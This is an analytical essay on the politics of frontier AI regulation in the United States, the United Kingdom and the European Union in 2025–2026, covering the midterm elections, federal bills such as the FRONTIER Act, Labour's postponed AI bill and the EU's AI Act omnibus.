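It is hardly surprising that voters can't tell the parties apart on AI, because each party disagrees with itself.

Trump and his advisers want light federal rules and no state ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, was one of the main advocates of pre-empting state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban set off a backlash in both parties, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Curi notes that even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to take it out. Trahan recounts that the White House next tried to add the ban to a defense bill. Only after that attempt also failed did Trump issue the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

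Another group of Republicans wants a national standard that imposes real duties. Its leading member is Jay Obernolte, whose bill with Trahan would create a uniform rule to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", in his office's words.

Republican populists support stricter regulation of frontier AI than most Democrats do. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On this issue, Hawley and Bernie Sanders are closer to each other than Hawley is to moderate Republicans or Sanders is to moderate Democrats.

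Progressive Democrats treat AI largely as a problem of corporate power. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers and has investigated how data centers affect electricity bills. But not all progressives want less AI. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a debate in which some organizers argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control.

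Other Democrats are closer to the industry. They want to embrace AI to beat China and win data center jobs, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a commission on AI whose co-chairs include Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. Advocacy groups complained that the commission's leaders had deep ties to large technology companies (Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026)). Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, accused the party's leaders of following the money.

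The commission's record doesn't quite fit that accusation. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state AI laws, and the commission publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats who like the industry can still dislike pre-emption because it takes power from states their party runs.

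### What Democrats advertised on

Technology companies became a common target of campaign ads in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October. Democratic campaigns ran such ads in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties ran them in 17. The group counted two ads mentioning Big Tech by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024.

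Tech Oversight puts total spending at around $60 million, or about $440,000 per race. The group wants Democrats to keep attacking the companies, so it has a reason to make the trend look large. But the ads ran in every toss-up race for governor and 86% of toss-up races for the Senate, and campaigns usually test a message before spending money on it in a close race.

Most of the ads were about something other than AI itself. The commonest themes were the cost of living and corruption:

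- **Household bills.** Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, told voters that data centers were pushing up their bills. An ad in Ohio's 10th district attacked Representative Mike Turner for backing Trump's budget law, which sped up data-center construction.
- **Corruption.** Ads tied Republicans to technology executives' donations, to the industry's tax breaks and to its payments for Trump's White House ballroom. James Talarico's campaign in Texas attacked his opponent, Ken Paxton, over money from technology donors.
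- **Less common subjects.** Some candidates promised to protect children online, called for pauses on data centers, linked AI to denials of health coverage or warned of AI's dangers.

Jobs are not among the main themes, although half of Americans told Pew in July that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

The count doesn't measure how often ads mentioned catastrophic risk. The group searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but none about weapons, extinction or loss of control. It would have missed an ad about engineered pandemics unless the ad also used one of the search phrases. Ads on catastrophic risk were probably still rare, because the group had a strong incentive to show the range of Democratic messages and mentioned general warnings about AI's dangers only in passing.

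Issue ownership helps to explain this. In June, YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) showed Democrats with a 20-point lead on health care, a 10-point lead on inflation and no lead on AI. If a campaign could persuade 5% of voters to choose on one issue, and those voters split as YouGov's respondents did, Democrats would gain 1 point in the margin on health care, half a point on inflation and nothing on AI. It therefore made sense for Democrats to talk about AI as a cause of high prices, an issue on which voters already leaned toward them.

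Tomorrow Together's ads came closest to addressing frontier regulation. The group planned to spend $4 million attacking four Republican incumbents, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, for voting to block state AI laws. Curi reports that the group's polls found voters more worried about blocking state AI laws than about data centers. But the campaign started less than a week before the election. The vote was also on the whole budget bill, so viewers may have taken the ads as another complaint about Trump's budget.

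Trahan concludes from exit polls and ballot measures that candidates who promised AI rules won, but most of them were Democrats in a very good year for the party. Journalists disagree about how much AI helped. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes. Both views are consistent with the claim in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, that candidates now have to take a position on AI.

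### The size of the majorities

Democrats flipped at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House, according to the Associated Press count that Franzen cited the next morning. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932. Republicans had held 53 Senate seats, so Democrats will have at least 54 if they lost none of their own. Hashim projected that morning that Democrats would have up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House.

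| What Democrats want to do | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 54 senators | Republicans needed with 56 senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | 60 in the Senate | 6 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 in the Senate | 13 | 11 |

Overriding a veto also takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, so Democrats would need 29 Republican votes even if they held 261 seats.

Democrats can do a good deal without Republican support. From January they will choose committee chairs, call executives to testify and negotiate government spending. Senator Ed Markey joked that the party would issue so many subpoenas that it would need new forests, Newsroom America reports. Lofgren, who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, hopes to lead the House Science Committee and told Reuters that the party would pursue "responsible regulations" while fostering innovation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New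 Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*.

### The bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its sponsors include three Republicans and two Democrats, and in September it was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

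The bill starts from the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk and their threshold of 10^26 operations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it goes beyond them:

- **Independent verification.** A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue that has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years must hire a verification organization, which a new official in the Commerce Department licenses. The organization can see unredacted records at any time.
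- **Emergency orders.** If the organization decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a final one, with renewals.
- **Fines.** Ordinary violations cost up to $1 million a day each, and breaking an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day.

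A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state laws. The bill's summary also lists stolen model weights and loss of control as reportable incidents without requiring, as the state laws do, that someone has been hurt.

In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but this bill would override them indefinitely.

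ARI also objects to the safety standard, which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a company might expect a model to produce $500 billion of benefits and see a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the company could release the model.

Trahan now calls such rules the minimum and is rewriting the bill. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. It would also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

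Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

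Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both the election and the safety groups' criticism came between the draft and the essay, so it is hard to tell which led the company to ask for more. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

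In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would criminalize today's AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority. This looks like a better starting point for negotiations, because most voters who accept a ban prefer safety standards when a poll includes that option.

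| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Voter concern it serves |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | Human control of AI; attacks using AI |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, if the risk is imminent | The same |
| Amodei's outline | Government can block risky training | The same, and the pace of AI |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress bans the systems in advance | Pace, human survival and distrust of the companies |
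| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No release before government testing | Human control of AI; attacks using AI |
| Planned bill on data-center energy costs | None | Household bills |
| Planned bill on product liability | None, though the threat of lawsuits may delay a release | Harm to children and other users |

Wilkins describes the last two as part of the "barrage" that Democrats are preparing. Those two are closest to the issues in the party's advertising. None of the frontier bills would reduce electricity costs or save jobs, and hardly any candidate campaigned on their provisions.

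### Whether a strong law will pass

Hashim expects a strong law in early 2027. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would require approval of the most powerful models, and it would override fewer state rules. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans, who would have less reason to fear Trump after his party's defeat. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him into that defeat. AI companies may also soften their opposition, since they must prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029.

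In a column summarized by Newsroom America, Casey Newton doubts that Democrats know what they want. He argues that people don't agree on what "safe" AI means, just as they didn't agree on how social media companies should handle posts. He also worries that the party has no plan for a filibuster or a veto, and that the people who could push a law through rarely talk to one another. For example, more than 800 local groups are fighting data centers, but they have little connection to the parents of children harmed by chatbots or to the safety super PACs.

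The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new Congress will have to settle for light rules that deal with the core concerns, because any bill must survive Trump's veto. Rijo (2026) thinks in *Democrats win Congress* that Republican plans to override state laws are finished for now. Smith and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to persist but think a federal standard is possible.

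The forecasts differ mostly over Trump. Even fairly generous guesses make a strong law less likely than not. If the House has a 90% chance of passing one, the Senate then has a 60% chance of finding 60 votes, and there is then a 40% chance that Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto, the chance of all three is about 22%. If Trump is as likely to sign as Hashim implies, the last figure could be 70%, which would raise the total to about 38%.

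A bill like the FRONTIER Act has better odds. It already has Republican sponsors, the companies want a single national rule, and Trump would get the pre-emption he has wanted since 2025. Democrats would be giving up laws their own governors signed, but with their majorities they could bargain for much more in return than they could a year earlier.

Democrats could also attach frontier rules to a bill that the president needs, as the White House tried to do with pre-emption. The annual defense bill is the obvious choice. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the legal shield that protects social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. Republicans who would never override a veto of an AI bill might override one to protect soldiers' pay. This would be a clear case of reinforcement, because a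 popular bill would carry a safety clause that could not pass alone.

### Polarization and the pull of 2028

A large majority can make an issue more partisan. In 2008 John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, campaigned for a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. Democrats won the White House and large majorities in Congress that November, and the House passed such a cap the next June by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. The Senate never voted on it, although Democrats held 60 seats for part of that Congress. Health care took up most of the legislative year, unemployment was near 10%, and senators from coal states feared higher energy prices. Climate policy has divided the parties ever since.

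Some of what happened to the carbon cap could easily happen to AI regulation. Democratic campaigns ran more than four times as many ads against technology companies as Republican ones did, and liberals have become much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. If Democrats pass a bill on their own and Trump vetoes it, Republican voters will hear from their own side that frontier regulation is a Democratic cause. But AI differs from the carbon cap in that auditing a few rich companies costs households nothing they would notice, and Republicans such as Hawley and Obernolte have already put their names to frontier bills.

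The next presidential election gives both parties reasons to compromise on AI regulation now and reasons to wait. Trump can't run again, so voters can punish only the next Republican nominee. Democrats may prefer campaigning against a veto to passing a compromise that takes the issue out of the campaign. Companies that expect a Democratic president in 2029 have some reason to accept a moderate law now, particularly one that overrides state laws.

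Possible Democratic candidates have been careful so far. In August 2026 Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one of nearly 20 gave a direct answer when asked whether they supported Sanders's demand that AI executives "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Unions are pressing them for strict rules, and Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) predicts that candidates will have trouble pleasing both the party's business wing and its progressive base. Former Obama and Biden officials have started a forum to define a center-left position, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Tomorrow Together is also trying to shape the party's agenda.

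Candidates who avoid saying whether AI should be stopped may still compete over who is toughest on AI companies, and the easiest issues to win on would be jobs, prices or children. Newsom, one of the most likely to run, can cite the country's first frontier AI law. His rivals can bring up his veto of a stronger bill if they think enough primary voters will care.

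## The United Kingdom

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, so ministers can't blame a filibuster or a president's veto when a bill fails, as American supporters of frontier regulation can. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill to create them, and they wanted an international agreement first.

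Most of the public agrees with the promise. Holmes's *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, in which 89% supported an independent regulator. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the YouGov poll. Neither question mentioned a cost. AI probably decides few Britons' votes. Immigration, the economy and health dominated 2025 polls on the country's most important issues, and no general election since then has tested whether AI affects votes.

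### The promise and its postponements

The July 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, repeated the aim of regulating the most powerful models but did not name a bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration.

Ministers then became steadily vaguer about their plans. In April 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government was "continuing to refine our proposals" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July the government was preparing a consultation (another transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). By November ministers promised only to update Parliament on the timing of "any consultations", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. A peer complained that Labour had adopted its predecessors'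 policy of "wait and see".

The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill instead. It would let businesses test products in "sandboxes" under a regulator's supervision. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ministers pointed to this bill when peers asked about AI legislation that summer. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, describes the change as a move to "a more targeted approach".

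Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, gave AI more prominence but did not revive the bill. At Labour's autumn conference, he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

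John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work, but the law doesn't forbid training. It also doesn't cover models trained abroad, which are the ones Britons mostly use.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for a global agreement: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also read out a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international standards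 before introducing any dedicated AI law.

### The reasons ministers give

**Access to American models.** On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it acted alone (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

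Britain could lose the institute's access to unreleased models, or it could lose the companies' products. The access is easy to lose because a company can refuse it while still selling to British customers. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had been negotiating with the companies and the US government to retain it (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Losing the products is much less likely, since developers have not left California over SB 53, but that law is only a partial precedent because it doesn't require government testing before release.

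The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

In February 2026 a minister told peers that the government would legislate "without stifling innovation" and keep the country competitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, but it concludes that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so safety rules would help growth. Ministers have reason to worry about investment in particular. American technology companies promised £31 billion during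 Trump's visit in September 2025, alongside a technology agreement that Washington suspended three months later in a wider trade dispute.

Reynolds described much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China, and compared having rules that apply to nobody with having all the players and no rules. The UK can't control what either country builds, but it could still require evidence of safety before a model goes on sale in Britain.

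None of these reasons involves voters' attention or a shortage of parliamentary time. Everyday economic concerns still mattered, because a government that has promised growth has a lot to lose if a technology company cancels an investment and blames a new law.

### What Parliament legislated on instead

Labour's manifesto promised, in the same sentence, binding rules for frontier developers and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour kept the second promise. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Deepfakes have identifiable victims, and banning them didn't put Britain's access to any frontier model at risk.

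Opposition politicians also pushed child safety up the agenda. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 for a social media ban that the government had not agreed to, and ministers later adopted the idea. No comparable defeat has forced them to act on frontier AI.

Copyright took up more time and may have delayed the frontier bill directly. In 2025 peers repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. MPs rejected the amendments each time, and the bill became law that June without them. *The Guardian* reported the same month that ministers now planned a broader AI bill covering both safety and copyright, which would take at least another year. The original plan was for a short bill on a handful of companies, and adding copyright brought in a dispute between musicians, publishers and technology firms. This is the clearest sign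 of crowding out in the British case, and it came before the government had published any of the bill's text.

The frontier provisions may yet pass as part of another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. In March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to it on superintelligence. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers were still considering how the bill could cover loss of control. That month the government tabled its own clause, which would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

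If Parliament passes that clause, it would be a good example of reinforcement, because worry about hacked hospitals would have led it to approve a testing power that ministers would not put in a bill of its own. AI agents had broken into government systems abroad that autumn, and Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security center received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the power would be weaker than compulsory testing because ministers could choose not to use it, and seven weeks after the government tabled the clause, Reynolds was arguing against making tests compulsory.

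### The campaign for binding rules

ControlAI has organized most of the pressure on ministers inside Parliament. It started this work in December 2024 with about three full-time advisers and no contacts in Parliament. Sixteen months later, 125 MPs and peers had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post that recommends funding the group. The statement calls AI an extinction risk and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules. The signatories make up less than a tenth of the two chambers' members.

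Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it and to seek a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposed the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that individual members' bills rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. This one therefore had almost no chance of passing without ministers' help.

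Other proposals are closer to existing laws on frontier AI. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September wanted licenses for advanced AI and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo (2026), *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Byrne's committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a duty to report incidents, a power to halt a model and a right for the state to examine one. On 19 November, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

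ControlAI's campaign is only weak evidence of electoral pressure. Many of its best-known supporters sit in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected, and ControlAI persuaded them mainly through private briefings. The group also helps members of the public write to their MPs.

Politicians also seem to find binding rules easier to support when they don't have to introduce them. Jonathan Camrose, who signed ControlAI's statement, was AI minister in the Conservative government that decided against such rules. Labour promised binding rules while in opposition, then postponed them after taking office.

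### Where the parties stand

The 2024 manifestos are the last full set of party policies, and all of them predate the warnings of 2026.

| Party | Votes in 2024 | Seats | Manifesto policy on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 34% | 411 | Binding rules for the few companies that build them |
| Conservatives | 24% | 121 | Research into safe use, but no binding rules |
| Reform UK | 14% | 5 | None |
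| Liberal Democrats | 12% | 72 | A regulatory framework for AI across all sectors |
| Greens | 7% | 4 | Precautionary regulation, in line with Europe |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 2.5% | 9 | None |

The parties promised even less on jobs and data centers. The Greens wanted to protect workers' rights when AI changed working conditions. Labour promised to remove planning obstacles to data centers, and the Conservatives offered public money for large computing clusters. The Liberal Democrats, Reform and the SNP made no specific pledge on either subject.

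Labour's position has changed the most since then. Narayan now promises that the government will "never leave working people to bear the cost" of AI, without naming a policy that would prevent this. Burnham's principle of independent checks on frontier models is close to what the manifesto implied, but he wants to agree on it with other countries first.

Some politicians in several other parties want stricter rules than their parties officially support. Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians signed the September letter on superintelligence. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a bill to create an AI regulator. Westminster controls most technology law, so the SNP can do little about developers itself. However, it runs the Scottish government, whose planning policy favors low-carbon data centers.

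Reform's opposition to new controls on technology companies is clearer than its position on frontier models. In 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. The law restricts what people see online, and Reform objects to it as censorship. That objection need not apply to a safety test for a model that could help design a weapon.

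### First-past-the-post and the next election

Britain elects MPs by first-past-the-post, where the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins, however small the share. This let Labour win 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. The result gave ministers the power to keep their promise at any time, since the Lords can delay most bills by only about a year and by convention don't block manifesto commitments. But their majority depended on narrow wins, as more than a hundred MPs won by less than five percentage points.

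In closely contested seats, even a small group of voters could matter. Suppose 1% of voters chose a party based on AI safety, and a third of them would otherwise vote Labour. Losing that third would lower Labour's vote share by about a third of a percentage point, enough to lose only the very closest constituencies. Far more voters choose based on immigration or household bills, so a party strategist would worry about them first.

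Reform came second in 89 of the seats Labour won in 2024. In these seats, a Labour voter who switches to Reform cuts Labour's lead by two votes, while one who switches to the Greens cuts it by one. Labour therefore has more reason there to worry about losing voters to Reform, which doesn't campaign for frontier regulation, than to the Greens, who have wanted stricter AI rules since 2024.

The next general election must take place by August 2029. Britain's G20 presidency lasts until the end of 2027, so a bill that waits for an international agreement would be unlikely to start before 2028 and might take most of a year to pass. Ministers would then introduce it as the election approached, when voters pay most attention to the economy and a canceled investment would do the most political damage. If the G20 reached no agreement, Reynolds's objection to acting alone would still apply.

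Fear of blame gives ministers a reason to act sooner. Labour put its promise in writing, and Burnham has published the AI Security Institute's warning, so any opponent could quote both after a serious accident. So far ministers have responded to the risk of blame with principles, the G20 plan and a taskforce that reports to the prime minister, all of which let them show concern without risking access to American models.

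## The European Union

Voters have less direct influence over AI rules in the European Union than in Britain or the United States, yet the EU has the strictest regulation of frontier AI of the three. This distance from voters helped EU lawmakers pass the rules in 2024 and keep them in 2026, when they delayed other parts of the AI Act. But the rules probably survived mainly because they cost European companies little, and few politicians have an electoral reason to insist on enforcing them.

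### How voters reach EU lawmakers

The unelected European Commission drafts almost every EU law and enforces some of them itself. Each national government nominates one commissioner, and the European Parliament approves the commissioners as a group. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, must agree on the text of each law.

Voters choose the Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) directly, but mostly for reasons other than AI policy. In 1980 the political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called European elections "second-order" because people use them to reward or punish their national government. About half of eligible Europeans voted in June 2024. In the Parliament's post-election survey, 42% of voters named prices and the cost of living as a reason for voting. MEPs had passed the AI Act only three months before the election, but it hardly featured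 in the campaign.

Ministers answer to national voters, who judge them on everything their government does. Most laws need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47%, so they need only one more state.

### How frontier models entered the AI Act

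The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and put no duties on the developers of general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while MEPs were still working on their amendments. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models. A dozen MEPs working on the Act replied with a letter promising rules for these models, and the Parliament voted for such rules in June 2023.

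In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on developers of foundation models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring and advised by President Macron's former digital minister. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a $500 million funding round backed by large German companies. Both governments hoped for a domestic rival to OpenAI. Smaller European software companies wanted to keep the duties, because they expected to bear more of the regulatory burden themselves if the model developers were exempt.

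Negotiators settled the matter in December after a final 37-hour round, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The law gives all developers of general-purpose models fairly light duties, such as documentation, and applies stricter ones only to models that pose systemic risk. The computing threshold for that category was high enough to exclude Mistral's models at the time. France still withheld its support until February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several MEPs complained that France had weakened the law for a European champion that was now working with a large American company.

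The public played a small part in this. ChatGPT's popularity made it awkward for MEPs to pass an AI law that ignored the chatbot, but the duties on catastrophic risk came from experts and from MEPs who listened to them. In June 2023 the German government's press office had a polling firm ask 1,506 people whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's planned rules were too strict. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed the answers and found that the people who had heard of the EU's plans were mainly those who looked for information about AI. When the government opposed binding duties on the largest models five months after the survey, it had little reason to fear that many voters would notice.

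### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind America's. He called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year and argued that the EU's many digital rules, including the AI Act, held back young technology companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made competitiveness the main theme of her second term.

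In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the drive to simplify EU law. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), a commissioner later blamed the national governments, which had shown "big reluctance" to pass the directive.

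In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have included the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began on schedule in August. In September Draghi suggested pausing only the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

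Voters' worries about the economy affected the AI Act only indirectly. They helped put growth at the top of every government's agenda, and companies and officials decided which rules were hindering it.

### What the omnibus delayed and what it kept

The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, five weeks before the first high-risk rules were due to start (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* sets out the new dates.

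| Part of the AI Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed a year, to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | Delayed four months for systems already on sale |
| AI in machinery | Now covered only by machinery safety rules |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Newly banned from 2 December 2026 |
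| Duties on general-purpose and systemic-risk models | Kept; in force since 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Kept; began on 2 August 2026 |

Officials justified the delays by pointing out that the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The delays add little catastrophic risk, because the uses classed as high-risk are mostly in areas like hiring, lending and medical devices. One exception is AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies.

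MEPs and governments added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had prompted to make sexualized pictures of real people. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) ties the ban to public anger over the images. This anger changed the law within months, despite the EU's distance from voters. The scandal was a focusing event with identifiable victims, and a bill on the AI Act happened to be open for amendment. Britain also banned deepfakes while its bill on frontier AI was still pending.

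### How the political groups voted

HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* record the Parliament's votes on the Act and the omnibus. Each cell gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
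| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy, then Patriots for Europe | 41–1–11 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | Did not exist | 0–0–22 |
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Members in no group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
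| Total | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

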